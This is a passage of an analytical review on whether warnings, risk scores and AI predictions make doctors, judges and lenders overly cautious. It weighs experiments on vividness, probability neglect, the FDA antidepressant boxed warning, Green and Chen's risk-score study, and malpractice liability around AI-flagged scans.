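Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and, according to Blondé and Girandola, concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Taylor and Thompson attributed the mixed results mainly to researchers having made messages vivid in many different and imprecise ways. Later experiments suggested why people believe in the effect anyway. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but these changed their own attitudes no more than pallid ones did. In another experiment, people who heard a concrete recording of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract one, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument.

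Blondé and Girandola's own meta-analysis is more favourable. It combines 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that randomly assigned people to a vivid or a pallid message. The vivid messages shifted attitudes by *d* = 0.31 and intentions by *d* = 0.39. Like *g* in the research on omission bias, *d* is a difference in standard deviations. Without the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. With an effect of 0.22, about 59% of people who saw the vivid message would have a stronger intention to follow it than the average person who saw the pallid one.

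The smaller estimates are probably closer to the truth. One experiment with 118 participants reported an effect of 2.22, which is hard to believe for a change in presentation. The published results also lean towards small studies with large effects, a common sign of publication bias. Blondé and Girandola consider this bias unlikely because their test for it was not significant, but the results were close to the threshold (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

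The effect was inconsistent across their four experiments on messages about health risks. In three, a picture or photograph strengthened people's intentions by 0.47 to 0.75 standard deviations compared with plain text or a scientific diagram. The fourth and largest experiment, with 142 participants, found no benefit from the photograph.

In the meta-analysis, vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was unpleasant, such as a disease, than when it was pleasant, such as a product for sale. Personal testimony seemed to change intentions more than other kinds of vividness did. A software alert has an unpleasant topic and rarely includes anyone's story, so vividness may matter less there than the average effect suggests. Most participants were students, and the experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not behavior.

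Wording can affect judgments even without vivid detail. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% preferred the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments that compared moral judgments of the same outcomes described in positive and negative terms. Some of the experiments involved medical choices made for other people. The average effect was *d* = 0.50 when different people read each version, but 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

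In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, describing the outcomes as deaths made people more willing to gamble. This complicates the argument about excessive caution, because it shows that negative wording does not always favour the safer option. Such wording could lead a doctor who is thinking about deaths from a disease to try a riskier treatment.

### Probability neglect

Some harms are frightening however plainly a warning describes them. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that most theories of choice treat people as if they calculated each option's value from its outcomes and their probabilities, and so leave out the role of emotion. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on a bad outcome and give too little attention to its likelihood, especially when the outcome arouses strong emotion.

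The best-known evidence is from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome and to state how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some participants the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Sunstein gives the median answers:

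| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Someone who paid in proportion to the risk would pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a bad outcome as to avoid a 1% chance. Neither group's payments rose nearly that much, and payments to avoid the shock stayed almost the same. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about 10 cents, but participants paid about $7, or 70 times as much. By the same reasoning, participants facing a 1% chance of the penalty paid five or six times too much to avoid it.

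These people's risk weight, in the sense used for loans and drugs, changed with the probability of the shock. It was enormous when the shock was unlikely and close to normal when it was almost certain. If doctors react to a frightening side effect in the same way, a warning will cause the most excess caution when the side effect is rare, and it will do little to help them distinguish a rare danger from a common one.

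The shocks and payments in the experiment were imaginary, and each participant saw only one probability. People find it hard to judge a small probability with nothing to compare it with, so some of the flatness may reflect confusion about the number. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found a similar pattern with pleasant outcomes, where people preferred the less emotional prize when it was certain and the more emotional one when it was unlikely. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated that test in *Many Labs 2*. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the result as a failure, with a very small effect in the opposite direction (*d* = −0.08). This weakens the general theory, but the replication did not directly test the response to shocks.

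Sunstein's experiment comes closer to testing wording alone. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs.

With the plain wording, students were willing to pay an average of $71 to eliminate a risk of one in a million and $194 to eliminate one of one in 100,000. With the gruesome wording, the averages were $133 and $241. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain wording and by 81% with the gruesome wording. The smaller increase with the gruesome wording is consistent with probability neglect, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

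Across both levels of risk, the gruesome wording raised the average payment by about 45%, but this increase was not statistically significant either. If the wording raised risk weight by the same proportion, the loan officer in the earlier example would stop lending at a default risk of about 7.1% instead of 10%. The officer would then turn away some good borrowers, but the experiment was too small to establish that the effect exists. Some students may also have inferred from the description that this cancer was worse than most, which would have given them a reason to pay more.

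Sunstein describes another study, on flight insurance, that shows the same tendency more clearly. People offered to pay more for cover against losses from terrorism than for cover against losses from any cause. No new fact about terrorism could justify the difference, because the second policy includes everything in the first.

Strong feelings about a risk do not always affect people's choices, however. In another study, people stated the most they would pay for risky investments. The prices they gave changed with the probability of a loss, but their reported worry hardly changed. Some people ignore small risks altogether. When researchers told participants that the chance of dying in an accident on a single car trip was 0.00000025, 90% said they would not wear a seatbelt. A warning that gives a tiny probability could therefore reassure some readers.

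### Fear among financial professionals

Professionals might be less open to such influences because they deal with risk every day. *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 162 people at a financial trade fair. Half saw a chart of a rising stock market and answered questions about how they would invest during a boom. The other half saw a falling market and answered questions about a crash. This technique, called priming, brings an idea to mind before an unrelated task.

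Everyone then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much to put into a risky asset. The asset had a 50% chance of paying two and a half times the amount invested and a 50% chance of paying nothing, so each franc invested returned 1.25 francs on average. A computer picked one participant in five to receive the actual proceeds. Those who had thought about a boom invested 57.7% of their money. Those who had thought about a crash invested 45.2%, so their expected winnings were about 6 francs lower per person.

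The participants knew the odds, so a change in perceived risk cannot easily explain the difference. In a second task with unknown odds, the crash group again invested less (41.9% against 50.3%), although the two groups made similar guesses about the chance of winning. The crash group also reported more fear. People who traded often or knew more about finance responded at least as strongly as the others.

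Cohn and colleagues can conclude only that an irrelevant chart changed the decisions of at least one group. Their experiment had no neutral group, so the chart of the boom may have made people bolder without the chart of the crash making anyone more cautious. The result therefore doesn't establish that a frightening cue makes people give more weight to a risk. There was also no correct amount to invest, since people may reasonably differ in how much they mind losing money.

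Attempts to find the effect in other people have failed. König-Kersting and Trautmann (2018), in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the experiment with students and found no difference in investment and no consistent emotional response to the charts. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people in total. The first used Cohn's charts and again caused little fear, so the other three used stronger cues. They still found no effect on risk taking, even when the cues changed how people felt.

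Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the original finding may be a fluke, overstate a small effect, or apply only to finance professionals. With their large samples, they would probably have detected an effect of the size Cohn and colleagues reported. They offered much smaller payments than the original experiment, a few dollars at most, but the students in the other replication had sums closer to the original ones. Neither replication recruited finance professionals, so the evidence about that group still comes from a single experiment.

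The charts also had nothing to do with the investment on offer, whereas a risk advisor's warning about a drug concerns the decision the doctor is making. That relevance could strengthen the warning's emotional effect, and it also gives the doctor a legitimate reason to respond.

### The boxed warning on antidepressants

The most serious real case is the FDA's warning to US doctors and families about antidepressants. In October 2003, the agency announced that the drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. A year later it ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

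The FDA based its warning on an analysis of 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients. In that analysis, which *Suicide in pediatrics* summarises, 4% of those taking antidepressants became suicidal in the first months, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. None of the patients killed themselves. The FDA told doctors to watch patients closely, ideally with weekly visits for the first four weeks and visits every two weeks for the next four, but it did not tell them to stop prescribing.

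Doctors who had not known about the trials learned something important from the warning. An extra two-in-a-hundred chance of becoming suicidal could be a good reason not to prescribe the drug to a mildly depressed teenager who would gain little from it, though the benefit could easily outweigh that risk for a severely depressed one. Some fall in prescribing was therefore justified, and the warning's effect cannot all be due to the emotional force of the word "suicide" or the prominence of the box.

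The fall seems to have been large, and it extended beyond prescriptions. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, reviewed 34 studies and relied on the 11 that met their standards for research design. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that they found declines of 20% to 40% in visits to doctors for depression and 20% to 50% in antidepressant use. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (2019) cites a fall of almost 40% in diagnoses of depression and notes that the increase in psychotherapy the FDA had expected did not happen.

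The FDA had asked doctors to monitor patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, but the only study in the review that measured this found no evidence that they did. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the review urges caution about this result because so little research exists.

The drop in visits and diagnoses is better evidence of overreaction than the drop in prescriptions. The trials gave doctors a reason to prescribe less and to see their patients more often, but no reason to diagnose depression less often. Part of the drop in diagnoses may have occurred because doctors in those years were diagnosing more young people with bipolar disorder.

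British regulators, by contrast, told doctors in 2003 not to treat depressed children with any of the SSRIs, the most common class of antidepressants, except fluoxetine. Wijlaars, Nazareth and Petersen (2012), in *Trends in Depression and Antidepressant Prescribing in Children and Adolescents*, examined the records of 1.5 million children and found that SSRI prescriptions then fell. The British regulators had asked for this reduction, but in the United States doctors and families responded to a request for closer attention partly by avoiding treatment.

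Soumerai and colleagues go further and argue that the American warnings probably caused deaths. The studies in their review found that after care declined, suicide deaths among young people and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose markedly. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) had already disputed this kind of claim, tracing it to a 2007 study that attributed a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the warning. The FDA ordered the boxed warning only in October 2004, too late to explain most of that year's increase, and the suicide rate barely changed in 2005. But the first announcement came in 2003, so some families may have reacted before the boxed warning was ordered.

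Spielmans and colleagues also criticise a later study that used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Two of the researchers whose earlier work was supposed to support this measure objected that it was a poor one. In the same study, the share of young people taking antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point. This could still be a large relative decline, because few young people take these drugs. If use fell from 2% to 1.4%, that would be a 30% drop but only 0.6 percentage points. But a change affecting so few people would then have to account for a rise in poisonings across the whole population.

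Soumerai responds to that difficulty by arguing that the warnings affected more than prescriptions. In Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020), he blames "fear and stigma" among young people, parents and clinicians. If he is right, some people who would never have taken an antidepressant also missed a diagnosis or other care. In a statement in Patient Care (2024), he adds that the changes were too sudden, simultaneous and consistent to be a coincidence.

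This reply makes a causal link plausible but doesn't establish it. The 2024 review set aside 23 of the 34 studies, which addresses some of the complaints about weak research, but it still uses poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The warning also reached the whole country at once, so there was no unwarned group of young Americans for comparison. Spielmans and colleagues point to later data in which antidepressant prescriptions and youth suicides rose together. Those data have the same weakness, since worsening depression could increase both. There is good evidence that care declined, but the number of deaths this caused, if any, is unknown.

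### How much weight vividness adds

The second premise is partly true of words and pictures. Vivid presentation appears to shift people's attitudes and intentions by around a fifth of a standard deviation, which would change the decision only in close cases. Dreadful but unlikely outcomes may have a much larger effect, but the most striking figures are for imaginary shocks. A large drop in care followed the boxed warning, which was prominent and described a terrible outcome. It is unclear from that case how much of the drop came from fear, how much from the new facts, and how much from doctors' worry about being sued.

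For most risk advisors, the smaller effect is the better guide. A drug alert is usually a few lines of dry text that the doctor has seen many times, and warnings tend to have less effect when repeated. A chatbot that describes a rare complication in detail to someone who has never heard of it can frighten them more. Risk scores contain almost no vivid detail, so if they make judges or lenders give more weight to risk, they must do it by drawing attention to risk in some other way.

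## An experiment that separates belief about risk from the weight given to it

Seeing a risk score may make people think about risk more than they otherwise would. Green and Chen tested this in an online experiment in which 2,140 Americans played the part of judges or government loan officers. Only some of them saw a risk score for each case.

The two groups' decisions alone could not show whether the score had changed how risky the loan officers thought applicants were or how much weight they gave to that risk. The two effects could cancel out if the score persuaded officers that applicants were safer than they had thought but also made the officers worry more about default.

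### The two-by-two design

Asking each participant for both a prediction and a decision would have made even those without a score think about the risk of default, which is the effect the score itself might have. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), a data visualisation paper, likewise warns that asking for a judgment may change the decision that follows.

Green and Chen therefore gave the two tasks to different people. In each setting, half of the participants saw the score. Within each half, about a quarter estimated the chance that a borrower would default, or that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The rest approved or rejected the loan, or released or detained the defendant.

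Everyone in a setting saw people drawn from the same set of 300 loan applicants or 300 defendants. Each applicant or defendant received about 18 predictions from people who saw the score and about 18 from people who did not. The researchers used the average prediction as the risk perceived by deciders who judged the same person under the same conditions.

The profiles came from real records of home improvement loans and felony cases, so the researchers knew who had defaulted and who had missed court or been arrested. They built their own scoring software from these records. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as riskier about 69% of the time, which is similar to the accuracy of tools in use. The figure for defendants was 67%. The score appeared as a percentage, with no recommendation, and the instructions for all participants included other considerations,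 such as a defendant's liberty.

### Loans

Predictors put the average applicant's chance of defaulting at 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it, which was closer to these borrowers' actual default rate of 15.3%. The deciders' rejection rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the score had changed the deciders' beliefs in the same way and changed nothing else, their rejection rate should have fallen sharply.

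Green and Chen then estimated how the chance of a refusal depended on perceived risk, with and without the score:

| Perceived risk | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown | Defendant detained, no score | Defendant detained, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 45.8% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| 70% | 50.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.8% |

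At every level of perceived risk, participants who saw the score were more likely to reject the loan. Seeing the score multiplied the odds of rejection by 2.09 for an applicant with no perceived risk, and by slightly more when perceived risk was higher.

These estimates explain why rejections hardly changed. Without the score, each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of rejection by 1.82, so the fall of 14.2 points should have multiplied the odds by about 0.43. But at the new average perceived risk of 24.3%, showing the score multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Multiplied together, the two effects come to about 1, so they almost exactly cancelled out.

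To estimate the effect on a larger group, the researchers applied their models to 4,231 other loan applicants. The simulated participants rejected 22.2% of them without the score and 23.2% with both changes. With the new beliefs but the old way of weighing risk, they would have rejected 14.9%. Out of 1,000 applicants, better information would have prevented 73 rejections, but the added weight on risk led to 83 more. Green and Chen describe this increase as an 8.3% reduction in government aid. It is 8.3 percentage points of all applications, or nearly 10% of the 851 loans that participants would otherwise have granted.

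Many of the additional people rejected would have repaid. If only their beliefs about risk had changed, participants would have rejected 11.5% of good borrowers, compared with 18.1% when the weight they gave to risk changed too.

The participants did not necessarily become too cautious. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant without the score was as likely to approve a loan as to reject it when the perceived risk of default was about 69%. With the score, the figure was about 52%. By the earlier formula, participants without the score treated a default as less than half as bad as a repaid loan is good, while those with it treated the two as nearly equal, so the risk weight doubled. If a default does nine times as much damage as a repaid loan does good, as in the earlier example, both groups were far too lenient and the score moved participants in the right direction.

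These limits are rough, because few applicants seemed close to that risky to the people who saw the score. A larger problem is that the experiment did not specify how good a repaid loan was or how bad a default was. A programme meant to help poor homeowners might reasonably accept many defaults. So the experiment can measure a change in caution, but it cannot show which group was closer to the right amount.

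### Bail

In the bail setting, the score lowered the average perceived risk only slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The score had a larger effect on how closely decisions followed perceived risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The odds of detaining a defendant with a 60% perceived risk were therefore about 6 times the odds for one with a 30% perceived risk when participants had no score, and nearly 14 times when they had one.

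Participants who saw the score detained fewer defendants below a perceived risk of about 42% and more defendants above it. A general increase in caution would have raised detention at every level of risk, as happened with loan rejections. The perceived risk at which a typical participant was equally likely to detain or release hardly changed, from about 46% to about 45%. Participants seem to have kept roughly the same threshold and applied it more consistently.

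In simulations with 4,375 other defendants, however, the change widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. It reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but by only 3.0 points for Black defendants. Participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, so a stronger response to risk increased the difference in treatment. At the same time, participants detained a smaller share of the defendants who would have returned to court without a new arrest (24.2% instead of 27.4%).

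These results only partly support the civil rights organisations that expected pretrial scores to make judges harsher. The score made participants harsher towards defendants who seemed dangerous and more lenient towards the rest, and fewer defendants of either race went to jail.

Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when they decide on bail, so the score strengthened that habit, whereas in the loan setting it drew attention to risk, which had been less prominent before. If so, an advisor would add the most caution to decisions in which people don't normally think much about risk.

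### Whether the deciders believed the score

The conclusion about loans depends on the assumption that the score changed the deciders' beliefs as much as the predictors'. But predictors had more reason to rely on the score. They could earn up to $1 for accuracy on top of a $3 fee, and the score was an estimate of the same thing they had to estimate, on the same scale, so they could copy it. Deciders received only the flat fee and did not have to give an estimate.

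If the deciders took in less of the good news about applicants, it takes less extra weight on risk to explain why they kept rejecting them. The published estimates show how much this matters for an average applicant:

| Fall in the deciders' perceived risk | Perceived risk with the score | Increase in the odds of rejection left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2 points, the same as for predictors | 24.3% | 2.4 times |
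| 7.1 points | 31.4% | 1.5 times |
| None | 38.5% | None |

Green and Chen respond to this objection in an appendix. Among the applicants whom predictors considered safer after seeing the score, deciders who saw it rejected nearly half of them more often than deciders who didn't. If the objection were right, the score would have had to make these applicants look safer to predictors but riskier to deciders, which Green and Chen find implausible.

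Chance could produce the same split, which weakens this reply. Only about 40 deciders judged each applicant with the score and about 40 without it, so the rejection rate for any one applicant would have varied by several points by chance. Even if the deciders had ignored the score, rejection rates would have been higher with the score for about half of the applicants and lower for the other half.

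Other results in the paper give better evidence that deciders did not ignore the score. Across applicants, for each additional point by which the score lowered perceived risk, the change in the rejection rate was 0.42 points lower on average. The same trend implies that applicants whose perceived risk stayed the same had a rejection rate about 7 points higher when deciders saw the score. That increase is hard to explain if deciders simply moved a fixed fraction as far as predictors did, because these applicants' rejection rate should then have stayed the same.

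The figures also fit an explanation in which deciders gave no added weight to risk. Deciders may have used the score to rank applicants by risk without noticing that applicants in general were safer than they had assumed. Someone who sees a default risk of 20% may think it fairly high, and would not compare it with the 38.5% they might have guessed, because no one asked them to guess. Rejections would then follow the score across applicants while the overall rejection rate stayed the same. On this account, deciders learned too little from the score to make the extra loans that its accuracy should have made possible.

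The participants' statements are consistent with either explanation. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much each should count. Those who had seen loan scores gave the likelihood of repayment 39 points, and those who had not gave it 41, which was not a statistically significant difference. In both settings, people who had seen a score expressed *less* support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that participants did not notice how the score had affected them, but participants would have given similar answers if the score had not changed how they weighed risk. The doubling of the odds of rejection is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the effect on risk weight.

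The bail result has a different weakness. People who see the same score probably make more similar predictions, so the average prediction is closer to what each decider believed. Decisions would then match the average prediction more closely, and the response to risk would look stronger even if no one had changed how much weight they gave it.

In the appendix, the researchers also consider whether the score made people more confident in their estimates. Greater confidence could explain the bail result, since people would act more firmly on both low and high risks. But it could not easily explain why loan rejections rose even for the safest applicants, and participants with a score did not report more confidence than the others. The researchers also reject the idea that the score merely added noise, because changes in decisions were related to changes in predictions in both settings.

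Another possible explanation is that the score lowered people's opinion of the benefits of lending, but Green and Chen doubt that the drop was large enough to explain the result. People also tend to see risky things as less beneficial, and because the score made applicants look safer, this tendency would have raised their opinion of the benefits.

### Replications and later work

No one appears to have replicated the experiment independently. Green and Chen ran an early version of the bail half twice, with 240 people in December 2019 and 250 people in May 2020, mainly to check that the pandemic had not changed how participants behaved. Average detention rates for the same 100 defendants were almost identical in the two trials (a correlation of 0.97), and the relationship between perceived risk and detention did not differ noticeably. This makes a chance result less likely in the bail setting,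 but any flaw in the method would have affected both trials. They did not repeat the loan half, which is the part that supports the argument about excessive caution.

All the participants were members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Green and Chen argue that professionals often show the same biases as laypeople. They cite, among other evidence, the experiment in which finance professionals invested less after seeing a chart of a market crash, but later studies of other groups failed to reproduce that result.

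McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a theory of how advice could change decisions apart from the information it contains. They suppose that a mistake feels worse, or costs more, when it goes against a recommendation. Someone who acts despite advice to play safe, and turns out to be wrong, suffers an extra loss *D*. Their threshold for acting drops from *B*/(*B* + *H*) to

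*B*/(*B* + *H* + *D*).

For the loan officer with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, an extra loss of 9 lowers the threshold from 10% to 5.3%. Under the same theory, if the advice is to lend and refusing a good borrower against that advice carries an extra loss of 1, the threshold rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 9 + 1), or about 18%.

This pattern resembles the bail result, if participants took a low score as advice to release and a high score as advice to detain. It fits the loan result less well, because rejections rose at low risks too, so participants would have had to read nearly every score as a warning. Participants faced no penalty for ignoring the score, so any extra loss would have come from their own feelings about the mistake. In real jobs, the loss could also come from audits or public criticism.

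There is little comparable evidence from professionals. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers asked judges to think aloud while using a pretrial risk tool. One judge's account was consistent with Green and Chen's findings, while another said they had "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and looked at the details of the case. Such interviews cannot separate a judge's beliefs about risk from the weight the judge gives to risk.

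The most useful data come from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction. For each possible problem, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The same person gave both the probability and the decision, so the researchers did not need to guess what the decision makers believed.

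The radiologists moved their stated probabilities only part of the way towards the AI's. In the model that best fitted the data, they gave the AI's information a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. This adds to the doubt about the loan experiment, because even people who have to state a probability may absorb only part of a prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the decisions to estimate how the radiologists weighed false alarms against missed problems. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed problem, which implies recommending follow-up once the probability passes about one third. But the researchers estimated a single weighting across decisions made with and without the AI, so their estimate can't show whether the AI changed it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of data from the same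 radiologists, doesn't test for a change either, because it derives each decision from the stated probability using a fixed cut-off of 50%.

A new analysis could estimate the balance separately for decisions made with and without the AI. If radiologists recommended follow-up at lower probabilities when they had the AI, that would be the first direct evidence of this kind from professionals. However, every radiologist had put a number on the risk just before deciding what to do about it, which is the problem Green and Chen designed their experiment to avoid.

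## Fear of blame: defensive medicine and warnings on record

Nobody could blame the participants in Green and Chen's experiment for making a bad loan or releasing a dangerous defendant. Professionals who use risk advisors face more personal risk from a bad decision, because patients can sue doctors and voters can remove judges. The third premise is that a recorded warning increases this risk. If a doctor dismisses an alert about bleeding and the patient then bleeds, the patient's lawyer can find the alert on file.

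### Two forms of defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears a lawsuit. Researchers divide it into assurance behaviour and avoidance behaviour. Assurance behaviour means adding tests or treatments of little or no medical value, such as a CT scan after a trivial bump on the head. Avoidance behaviour means keeping away from legal risk, for instance by turning down trauma patients or refusing to do a dangerous operation, and it can leave patients with less care than they need.

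Surveys suggest that nearly all doctors in risky specialties practise some defensive medicine. In 2003, Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six such specialties. *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*, a summary of their 2005 paper, reports that 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 43% said they used clinically unnecessary scans. Among the 148 emergency doctors, 70% said they often ordered more tests than a patient needed, compared with 59% in the other specialties. Only 13% of the emergency doctors said they avoided high-risk patients, compared with 39% of the others, perhaps because an emergency department has to take whoever arrives.

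Later surveys in other countries found similar rates. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 study of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites an estimate that about three quarters of doctors worldwide practise some defensive medicine. Avoidance seems to be as common as extra testing in Egypt, where *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, a survey of 340 doctors, reports that 80% had ordered unnecessary investigations, 82% had avoided high-risk procedures and 80% had avoided high-risk patients.

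These figures measure how many doctors report practicing defensive medicine, so they are a poor guide to how much care is defensive. A doctor who orders one needless scan a year and a doctor who orders one every day may both answer yes. Doctors may also misjudge their own motives, since a scan that protects against a lawsuit can also settle a real doubt about the diagnosis. The Pennsylvania doctors had a particular reason to blame lawyers, because the researchers surveyed them during a volatile period for malpractice insurance, according to Newswise.

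Doctors who had faced malpractice claims were no more likely than their colleagues to report defensive practices, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not depend closely on a doctor's own experience. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) cites other research showing that doctors often misunderstand their legal risk and that policy changes do little to change how they see it. An alert could therefore make doctors more defensive even if no court would hold it against them.

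### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

To measure how much care doctors provide because of the threat of lawsuits, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such patients in the US Military Health System. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base, but retirees and family members can. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital, including active-duty personnel, can sue.

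Military and civilian hospitals also differ in ways unrelated to the right to sue, which would distort a simple comparison of active-duty patients on and off base. Frakes and Gruber measured those differences using the other patients, who can sue in both places. In a hypothetical example, an average hospital stay costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base for active-duty patients, and $9,500 on base and $10,000 off base for family members. The unrelated differences make family members' care $500 cheaper on base. If they also save $500 on active-duty patients, the remaining $500, or 5% of the off-base cost, is the effect of immunity.

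This comparison could still mislead if, for example, the sickest active-duty patients tended to choose civilian hospitals. To address that problem, the researchers used a series of base hospital closures, which forced many active-duty patients to use civilian hospitals and so gave them the right to sue. Family members who made the same move could sue both before and after it.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that both methods gave about the same answer. Frakes and Gruber used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on inpatients. When patients could not sue, doctors spent about 5% less on their care and did 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no measurable harm to patients, including in death rates and hospital readmissions.

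If doctors can do so much less testing without patients faring worse, many of the extra tests were probably excessive. But active-duty personnel are healthier than most people, and a rare missed diagnosis is hard to detect among them. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they may respond to legal pressure differently from doctors who earn a fee for each test. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence for the 5% figure "suggestive".

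The figure may also understate the effect of blame. Military doctors treat service members' families, who can sue, and they may carry cautious habits over to patients who cannot. Even when patients cannot sue, doctors can still face other kinds of blame, such as a reprimand from a superior. The small effect on spending is compatible with the surveys, because nearly every doctor could practise defensive medicine occasionally without adding much to hospital spending.

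Frakes and Gruber also studied births in the military system, where immunity had the opposite effect. Doctors there performed more caesarean sections when patients could not sue. This is surprising because people often describe unnecessary caesareans as assurance behaviour by doctors who fear complications during labour. But the operation can itself injure the mother, and omission bias may lead people to blame a doctor more for that injury than for one caused by waiting. Alternatively, doctors who could not be sued may have operated for convenience, since a caesarean is usually quicker than a long labour. In that case, the threat of lawsuits was preventing bad care rather than making doctors too cautious.

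In the same health system, legal pressure led to more tests and fewer caesareans. Fear of blame seems to push people towards whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards. An extra blood test rarely injures anyone, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit will usually order it, but an operation can itself lead to a lawsuit. An advisor that increased this fear could make a radiologist order more scans and a surgeon refuse more operations.

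### How jurors treat an ignored warning

The 2025 experiment with hypothetical malpractice cases found that jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had detected. It also tested whether AI can protect a radiologist. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown recruited 1,334 adults and varied whether the case mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

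In the brain bleed case, half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, about six percentage points fewer than when the case did not mention AI. A gap that small could be due to chance in groups of this size. The share siding with the patient rose by much more than that when the AI had found the bleed, so having a correct warning on record hurt the radiologist more than a mistaken all-clear helped.

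Some participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it marks as clear that actually show the disease. When the AI had missed the bleed, a third of the participants who knew this rate sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't. Brown University quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Knowing that the AI could miss a bleed may have made the radiologist's mistake easier to forgive. Bernstein says that learning about the AI's errors also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. If so, the blame for ignoring a warning depends partly on whether a court hears how often the software raises false alarms.

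A second experiment by the same group tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, describes a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors then give the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The 282 participants read one of two versions, which differed in when the radiologist had looked at the scan:

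| What the radiologist did | Participants who faulted the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read the scan before seeing the flag and again afterwards | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0002). Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, compares the double-reading result with the 56.3% who faulted the radiologist when no AI was involved. By that comparison, reading the scan first removes the whole penalty for contradicting the AI. However, the 56.3% comes from the 2025 experiment, since every participant in 2026 read about a radiologist who used AI. Comparing separate groups from two experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within the new study.

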